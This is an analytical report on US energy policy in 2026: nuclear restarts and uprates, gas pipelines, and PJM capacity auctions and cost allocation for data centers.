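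The second restart, the Crane Clean Energy Center, is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, says the plant is ahead of schedule and will return to the grid in 2027. Regulators have removed two obstacles this year. In June, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September, the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) adds that Constellation has applied for an exemption and three license amendments.

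The Palisades and Crane nuclear restarts both began before the council existed. Holtec announced its plan to restart Palisades in 2022, and Congress provided federal money for it while Biden was president. Constellation announced the Crane restart in 2024. The Trump administration has since helped, most clearly with a $1 billion loan for Crane in November 2025.

The newest large offer is for uprates, modifications that let an existing reactor produce more power. In October 2026 the department offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to add 1.1 GW at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The plants are in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania, and the loan would also pay for modernization (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US government loan to support Constellation uprates*). Constellation must meet the department's terms before it can borrow. Uprates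 attract less attention than new reactors, but they need no new site and could deliver more power than the two restarts if the department reaches its 5 GW target.

The Energy Department was much slower to award money for research and new technology. The EFI Foundation's *DOE's 2025 in Review* (2026) found that during 2025 the department obligated just 2% of the near-record $80 billion it had available "for science and energy innovation", or about $1.6 billion. Obligating money means legally committing to spend it, for example by signing a grant. The foundation's founder, Ernest Moniz, was energy secretary under President Barack Obama. The figure doesn't cover the department's other spending or measure how much power any project added.

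EFI also found that the department had canceled hundreds of projects, lost many staff and invited few new applications. The limited awards it made favored nuclear energy, which fits the administration's priorities. They include $800 million in December 2025 for small reactors that Holtec and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, plan to build. EFI described the White House budget office as the leader of a "command-and-control" energy policy and the council as a coordinator of agencies. If that is right, the council had limited influence in its first year over the department's largest pool of funding. The loan offers of 2026 show that the department can direct large sums to nuclear power, but they don't resolve EFI's doubts about whether it can use the rest of its budget.

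### Gas plants, pipelines and exports

Gas projects affect the grid in different ways, though the administration often presents them as a single program. A power plant turns gas into electricity. A pipeline carries fuel, which may go to power plants or to home furnaces. An export terminal sends gas abroad and adds nothing to US power supply.

Few new gas plants are opening. Developers planned to add only 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026, according to EIA figures cited by Maize (2026). A major reason is a shortage of gas turbines, the machines that drive the generators. Gulf News' *AI-era electricity demand fuels record US solar and storage buildout* reports that the shortage is slowing new plants and making the country rely more on renewables and batteries. Faster federal permits cannot fix the shortage, so developers with every approval still have to wait for turbines.

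Some companies are building gas plants just for AI. Williams, the pipeline company behind both projects in the table, has four under construction for data centers in Ohio, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Williams 3Q* (2026). These plants can keep some new demand off the grid, but a plant that serves only its own data center adds no power for other customers.

The Northeast Supply Enhancement (NESE) would expand an existing pipeline system that carries Pennsylvania gas to New Jersey and New York. Its most disputed section runs under Raritan Bay, where opponents say dredging would stir up mercury and other toxic sediment. New Jersey rejected the roughly $1 billion project in 2019, and Williams canceled it in 2024. Trump then sought to revive it. In May 2025 his administration lifted its ban on building Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm, as part of a deal in which New York would reconsider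 Williams' pipelines. *US court vacates key NJ permit for Williams NESE gas pipe* (DiSavino, 2026) notes that Governor Kathy Hochul did not promise to approve them.

Both states approved NESE in November 2025. *US appeals court deals blow to natural gas pipeline* (Misdary, 2026) attributes the quick approvals to pressure from the Trump administration. The project therefore looked like a success for federal deal-making at the council's anniversary, and Williams broke ground in April 2026. But in September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled New Jersey's water permit. A lawyer for NRDC, one of the groups that sued, said the state had approved the pipeline without ensuring that it would meet every water-quality standard.

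Williams initially expected no delay, according to MarineLink's *US Court Reverses NJ permit for Williams NESE Natural Gas Pipeline* (2026). On 22 October, the court refused to rehear the case, and New Jersey must now reconsider the permit, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *3rd Circuit Denies Rehearing; NESE Pipeline Timeline Now at Risk* (2026). In November, Williams' managers admitted that the ruling could keep the pipeline from opening in time for the following winter. Political pressure probably got NESE its permits sooner, but New Jersey's permit did not hold up in court.

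The Constitution pipeline, which would carry gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania into New York, has made less progress. New York denied it a water permit in 2016, and Williams canceled it in 2020 but later revived it with Trump's support. State regulators opposed it again in January 2026, shortly before the council's anniversary. Anchondo's *FERC details plans for environmental review of Constitution gas line* (2026) reported that FERC planned to issue an environmental review in late August. In October the Energy Department offered up to $42 million toward permits and other preconstruction work. Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) questioned why a company with rising profits needed the money. Williams' target date is the end of 2028, but Marcellus Drilling News, which covers the gas industry, noted that the company did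 not mention the pipeline in its latest quarterly update.

Alaska LNG still lacked a final investment decision at the anniversary. The project could matter a great deal for Japan's energy security, but it would do little for data centers in Ohio or Virginia.

### What the country has added

A Washington Post analysis from July 2026, excerpted in thinc.blog's *Trump’s “Energy Emergency” Gives No Relief to Ratepayers* (2026), judged the administration by the gigawatts added to the grid. Analysts told the Post that the administration had yet to deliver. One analyst, named King, said its policies had done more to subtract renewables than to add coal, nuclear or gas: "They haven't facilitated much addition at all." The Post also reported that the Energy Department was offering $17.5 billion in loans for nuclear energy, while the Interior Department had announced about $2.7 billion in spending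 since March to buy back offshore wind leases.

The EIA's data support part of this criticism. Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 GW for 2026. The 2026 plans include 43.4 GW of solar, 24.3 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas, but no new coal or nuclear plants. Developers don't always finish on time, but results from the first half of the year show a similar pattern. North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables, battery storage added 61.3 GW* (2026) reported that the SUN DAY Campaign, which promotes renewable energy, had used EIA data to calculate that renewables and batteries added 61.3 GW in a year.

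The country is adding a great deal of capacity, but very little of it is the kind the administration promotes. The totals overstate how much energy solar and batteries supply, because a solar farm reaches its full capacity only in strong sun and a battery stores energy that another plant has to generate. Even so, the gap with gas is large. If the new solar farms average a quarter of their maximum output, 43.4 GW of them will produce as much energy in a year as about 11 GW running nonstop, which is more than the new gas plants could produce even if they never shut down.

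Many of the projects now opening were planned before Trump returned to office, so it is too early to blame the administration for the small number of new gas and nuclear plants, or to treat the solar boom as proof that its policies do no harm. In July 2025, just after Trump signed a law that rapidly phases out tax credits for wind and solar, an expert interviewed in Inside Climate News' *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot* expected the change to take a long time to affect the power system, and to slow the growth of renewables rather than reverse it.

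### Leaving out wind and solar

The council does not help wind and solar projects. Burgum contrasts "energy addition" with what he calls the "fantasy" of an energy transition, and argues that weather-dependent sources cannot replace plants that run at any hour.

Lake made the more detailed case, based on his experience in Texas. The state has about 40 GW of wind and almost 35 GW of solar, but he said it still has to rely on gas, coal and nuclear plants every 30 to 45 days. More wind turbines don't help when there is no wind, he argued, so customers "pay twice", once for the wind and solar farms and again for the plants that back them up. He said batteries might help occasionally but run out quickly. The Energy Department's figures for Winter Storm Fern support his concern. At the storm's peak, wind supplied 8% of the power across the affected regions and solar 2%, while fossil fuels and nuclear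 supplied 86%.

Critics reply that wind, solar and batteries are the quickest way to get more power. In *6 Records Solar and Storage Have Crushed* (2026), the Solar Energy Industries Association, the industry's trade group, calls solar and storage among the cheapest and fastest resources to deploy and reports that batteries met 44% of California's demand at one point on the evening of 9 July. Solar and wind produced 40% of Texas's electricity at 5 p.m. on 6 July, when demand reached its highest level of the year so far, according to E&E News' *Trump tried to kill renewables. They're growing anyway*.

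Solar farms produce plenty of power on a sunny July afternoon, but wind and solar together produce little on a windless winter night. Lake is right that a grid needs enough other power for the hours when both fall short. That is a good reason to keep backup plants, but it doesn't justify halting construction of wind and solar farms, which save fuel whenever they run. The case for excluding them is especially weak now, because data center developers want power within a few years and gas turbines are scarce.

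The administration has gone beyond withholding the council's help and halted permits for wind, solar and storage projects. A Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee document cites industry counts of 30 GW of onshore wind, 73 GW of solar and 43 GW of storage halted. Developers probably would not have built all of these projects, and the trade groups that supplied the numbers have an interest in making them large. The halt on storage is the least consistent with Lake's argument, because batteries can supply some of the backup that he says wind and solar lack.

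## Power for data centers in the PJM region

The electricity deal the council can most directly claim is an agreement that Burgum and Wright signed with the 13 governors in PJM's territory in January 2026. It called for more than $15 billion of new power plants, with data centers paying for them. By early December, PJM had postponed the special auction for these plants to March 2027. The clearest result so far is the extension of a price cap that governors first negotiated before the council existed.

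### How the capacity auction works

A power plant in PJM earns money for the electricity it generates and can also earn capacity payments for promising to be available in a future year. PJM sets these payments by auction. It forecasts the highest demand for a year that runs from June to May, adds a reserve and asks plant owners for offers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains that every winning plant receives the same price, which depends on the offers at the margin. PJM counts only accredited capacity, which is a plant's maximum output reduced for the risk that it fails when the grid most needs it.

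Data centers can raise everyone's costs because PJM pays a single price for capacity. If forecast demand grows faster than supply, PJM has to accept more expensive offers and pay the higher price for all the capacity it buys, including capacity from plants that are decades old. In the auction for the year beginning June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt per day. In the next four auctions it was $269.92, $329.17, $333.44 and $325, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). At $325, a plant with 1,000 MW of accredited capacity earns about $119 million a year before it sells any electricity.

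Much of the new demand is forecast demand from data centers that haven't been built. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for unbuilt ones, Utility Dive reported. Across the last four auctions, the monitor put the data centers' share at $29.4 billion, or 46%, according to BTW Media. New Jersey's investigators also blamed the supply side, finding that obstacles outside the market slow new plants and that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will appear or how PJM will change its rules.

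### What the council and the governors signed

Burgum and Wright signed the National Energy Dominance Council's *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026) on its behalf on 15 January. The governors signed that day or the next. PJM did not sign, and the legal blog Gravel2Gavel pointed out that Trump had chosen a "non-binding" statement over an executive order. The governors promised to use "all available authorities" to make their states' utility commissions charge new data centers for the plants. They exempted data centers that had secured their own capacity or agreed to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power.

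The rest of the statement consists of requests to PJM, which needs FERC's approval to change its market rules. The table is based on the list in Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026).

| Request in January 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend the price cap to the next two capacity auctions | FERC approved the extension in April |
| Start a special auction by September, with 15-year price guarantees | PJM plans to open bidding on 1 March 2027 |
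| Charge data centers for the new plants | PJM sent FERC a revised plan in October |
| Include only data centers with firm commitments in demand forecasts | Utilities have cut their forecasts, and the market monitor wants further cuts |
| Study new plants' grid connections faster | PJM has a temporary fast track for up to 10 projects |
| Reform the capacity market before the May 2027 auction | PJM was still discussing reforms in July |

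The council announced more than the signatories had agreed to. According to the Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026), "a coalition of leading technology companies has committed to funding" the new plants. The announcement named no companies, and none signed the statement. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) was more accurate, saying that the officials were "urging" PJM to act. CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* likewise reported a call for companies to pay. A developer can borrow against a contract with a technology company, but not against a request that PJM eventually bill that company.

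### What $15 billion would buy

Under the agreement, developers would pay for construction and recover the money over many years, partly through capacity payments. The agreement did not create a $15 billion fund. In Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, put the cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant, an efficient type that reuses its waste heat, at about $3,000 per kilowatt. At that price, $15 billion would buy about 5 GW.

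In PJM's auction, those 5 GW of new gas plants would provide about 4 GW of accredited capacity if they were rated like PJM's reference plant, which PJM's price cap implies is accredited at about 79% of its maximum output. The shortfall in the July 2026 auction was 6.8 GW. Filling it with gas plants alone would require building about 8.6 GW, at a cost of roughly $26 billion.

### How much the agreement changed

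PJM was already working on several of these ideas. In December 2025, FERC had told it to report by 19 January on a faster route to the grid for plants ready to be built, changes to its emergency purchasing rules, and better demand forecasts. PJM was also finishing its own fast-track talks about data centers. Its board announced the outcome on 16 January, a day after Burgum and Wright signed, and ordered staff to prepare an emergency purchase of capacity.

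The Governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) claimed some of the credit for the plan in a letter to PJM. They wrote that they were glad the Trump administration recognized "the merits of our efforts", which included a price cap and charging data centers for new plants. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the plan in *EEI Statement on President Trump–Governor Proposal to Protect Customers* (2026).

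The signatories still probably influenced PJM. Its existing rules provided for an emergency purchase after three consecutive auctions fell short, and only one had done so by January. PJM later adopted the September start and 15-year term that the signatories requested. In January, its board was undecided about the price cap because a cap can discourage investment, but PJM then asked FERC to extend it. The council helped unite the White House and governors of both parties behind these requests, which made the requests harder for PJM to refuse.

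### The July auction

In July 2026, PJM held its regular auction for capacity from June 2028 to May 2029. The price reached the cap of $325, and PJM bought $16.4 billion of capacity at that price. PJM (2026) reported that supply fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which it sets so that customers should lose power because of a shortage no more than once in ten years. The shortfall was slightly larger than the one in December 2025, the first that PJM as a whole had recorded. Blackouts are not certain in 2028, but PJM expects a reserve of 14.7%, against a target of 20.6%, which would leave less room for plant failures or extreme weather.

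New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW of the capacity, down from 774 MW in the previous auction and 2,668 MW in the one before that. PJM's total still rose by 3.7 GW, mostly because PJM gave existing plants better ratings, some coal plants converted to gas, and plants that had skipped the previous auction returned. The auction results show no sign that investment had started to recover, though the January agreement could hardly have produced finished plants in six months.

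Suppliers see more promise in proposed projects. Todd Snitchler heads the Electric Power Supply Association, a trade group for competitive power producers. In a July statement reported by Power Magazine, he cited 811 projects totaling about 220 GW in PJM's latest round of connection requests. He also warned states against letting utilities build plants at the expense of customers who cannot switch supplier. Developers often withdraw projects at this stage, however, so these requests may add less than 220 GW to PJM's supply.

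### The special auction slips to 2027

PJM designed the special auction for new resources only. Under the rules in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each winner would receive a guaranteed capacity price. If a plant won at $500 per megawatt per day and the regular auction price was $325, customers would pay it the extra $175. The average guaranteed price could not exceed $555. All guarantees would end in May 2043, so a plant that opened in June 2028 would get 15 years, while one that opened in June 2032, the latest date allowed, would get 11. Sutton doubted that $555 alone would persuade anyone to build a large gas plant.

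PJM also began matching data centers with developers who could supply them with power under private contracts. It asked for proposals on 9 June, expected the first matches in August and planned to continue for six to nine months. Any contract for new supply would reduce the amount PJM had to buy. PJM mentioned no signed contracts in its account of the program at the end of October.

PJM had planned to accept bids from 30 September to 21 October. On 29 September, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months over how to divide the costs, what collateral to require from the utilities and retailers that buy power for customers, and what a utility would owe if it left PJM. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026) reports that FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC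 chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would now open on 1 March 2027 and PJM would publish the results on 10 May. In November, Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW in the auction, down from about 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. At BNP Paribas's construction cost and the same 79% rating, supplying 630 MW would require about $2.4 billion of gas plants, less than a sixth of the $15 billion that the council announced.

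If the missing data centers were never going to be built, a smaller purchase would spare customers from paying for plants they don't need. But earlier auctions may then have charged them for demand that will not arrive. State consumer advocates and the market monitor cited this concern in urging PJM to delay its next regular auction, scheduled for December. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

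### Connecting data centers

New supply solves only part of the problem, because data centers also need permission to connect. Some developers want co-location, placing a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. The data center may need less from the transmission system, but developers often still want the grid as a backup, and regulators must decide how much to charge for that service.

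In a letter dated 23 October 2025, Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting customers of 20 MW or more, including co-located ones (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). After considering hundreds of comments, FERC decided that ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On 18 June 2026, it instead ordered each of the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend or change its own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the decision.

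The order to PJM covers how large customers apply for service and how PJM studies their requests. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) adds that FERC questioned the lack of a standard agreement making these customers bear the cost and risk of the grid upgrades they need. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC had failed to address how PJM divides the cost of those upgrades.

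FERC handled co-location in a separate case, which it opened on 20 February 2025, eight months before Wright's letter. It was concerned that PJM's rules were unclear about rates and conditions. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create new transmission services, including ones that let a co-located customer pay for a limited amount of grid power, either guaranteed or interruptible.

FERC was already working on clearer rules for co-location when Wright intervened, and this history does not support the idea that his directive lifted a ban. In November 2024, PJM told FERC that proposed co-located customers needing nearly 8.5 GW had already requested studies, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. Unclear rules can still delay a project almost as effectively as a ban, and Swett said clearer ones would help release a bottleneck.

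The 8.5 GW figure covers proposed data centers, not connected ones. The new services can have connected little, if any, capacity by mid-2026, because in June FERC accepted only part of PJM's co-location rules and ordered more changes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that none of the new services was "fully finalized". Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) reports Commissioner Chang's concern that co-located data centers using little transmission service could leave other customers with a larger share of the grid's costs. A measure of the capacity connected through these reforms would have to exclude data centers that connected under the older rules.

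PJM and the governors also disagreed about what data centers should do when power is short. In January, PJM's board wanted those without new supply of their own to use less power or switch to backup generators for a limited number of hours a year. PJM later dropped the mandatory version. In June, the PJM Governors Collaborative (2026) urged PJM to restore the requirement, arguing that it would protect existing customers and give data centers a reason to pay for new plants. In October, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large customer but rejected its proposals for an interim service and for customers that bring their own capacity. FERC found that parts of the rejected proposals appeared to exceed its jurisdiction and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair.

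### What households pay

Burgum said the plan would power the region "without charging its citizens a cent", and the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) promised that they would not pay "a dime" for the new plants. PJM could not guarantee this, because states control how utilities divide costs among customers. Its July plan would divide the costs among local areas, and if a utility did not assign them to data centers, PJM would charge everyone in the area, including households. In May, PJM (2026) had written to remind the governors of their promise to prevent this.

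PJM's October revision ties each area's share of the cost of new plants more closely to growth in demand from large customers, but state regulators still have to decide how much of that share data centers pay. Even if regulators charge data centers for every new plant, households will keep paying their share of the regular auction, where data centers have already raised the price.

In March 2026, the White House introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which large electricity users are supposed to pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) cited the pledge while backing FERC's demands for a better division of costs. The pledge states the right goal for protecting households, but in PJM that protection depends on rules FERC approves and rates state commissions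 set.

The price cap has done more for customers so far. Without it, the July auction would have cost about $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than it did, according to a PJM simulation reported by Power Magazine. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania estimates that the cap will save his state's households about $207 each, or 9% of an average residential bill. The cap came from a complaint he filed against PJM in December 2024 and a settlement the next month, so the council can claim a part only in extending it. One drawback is that the cap hides where PJM most needs new plants. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, defended it by saying that developers might not be able to build quickly enough to respond to higher prices anyway.

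The administration blames high prices on policies that favored wind and solar and closed older plants. The Energy Department says that PJM "forced" nearly 17 GW of reliable plants offline under Biden. This is separate from the 17 GW of coal capacity that the council says stayed open. The department's own fact sheet gives the period as 2020 to 2025, which includes the last year of Trump's first term and most of the first year of his second. Plant owners usually decide whether to close. Still, losing supply pushes up prices, and the largest increase, from $28.92 to $269.92, came in an auction that PJM held in July 2024, while Biden was president. The administration's explanation omits demand from data centers, to which the market monitor attributes almost half the cost of the auctions since prices jumped.

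During the 2024 campaign, Trump promised to halve energy and electricity prices within 12 months, or 18 at most. Eighteen months after he took office, PJM's capacity price was 2.5% lower than in the previous auction, and Power Magazine attributed the drop to the formula for the price cap.

Capacity is only one part of a household's bill, so retail prices are a better test of Trump's promise. Comparing January with April of the same year is misleading because many households use less electricity in April, so fixed monthly charges add more to the average price per kilowatt-hour even if rates have not changed. Comparing April 2026 with April 2025 removes most of this effect, but in PJM it would still include the ninefold rise in capacity prices that took effect in June 2025, which PJM had set before Trump returned to office. The price from the July 2026 auction will not take effect until June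 2028.
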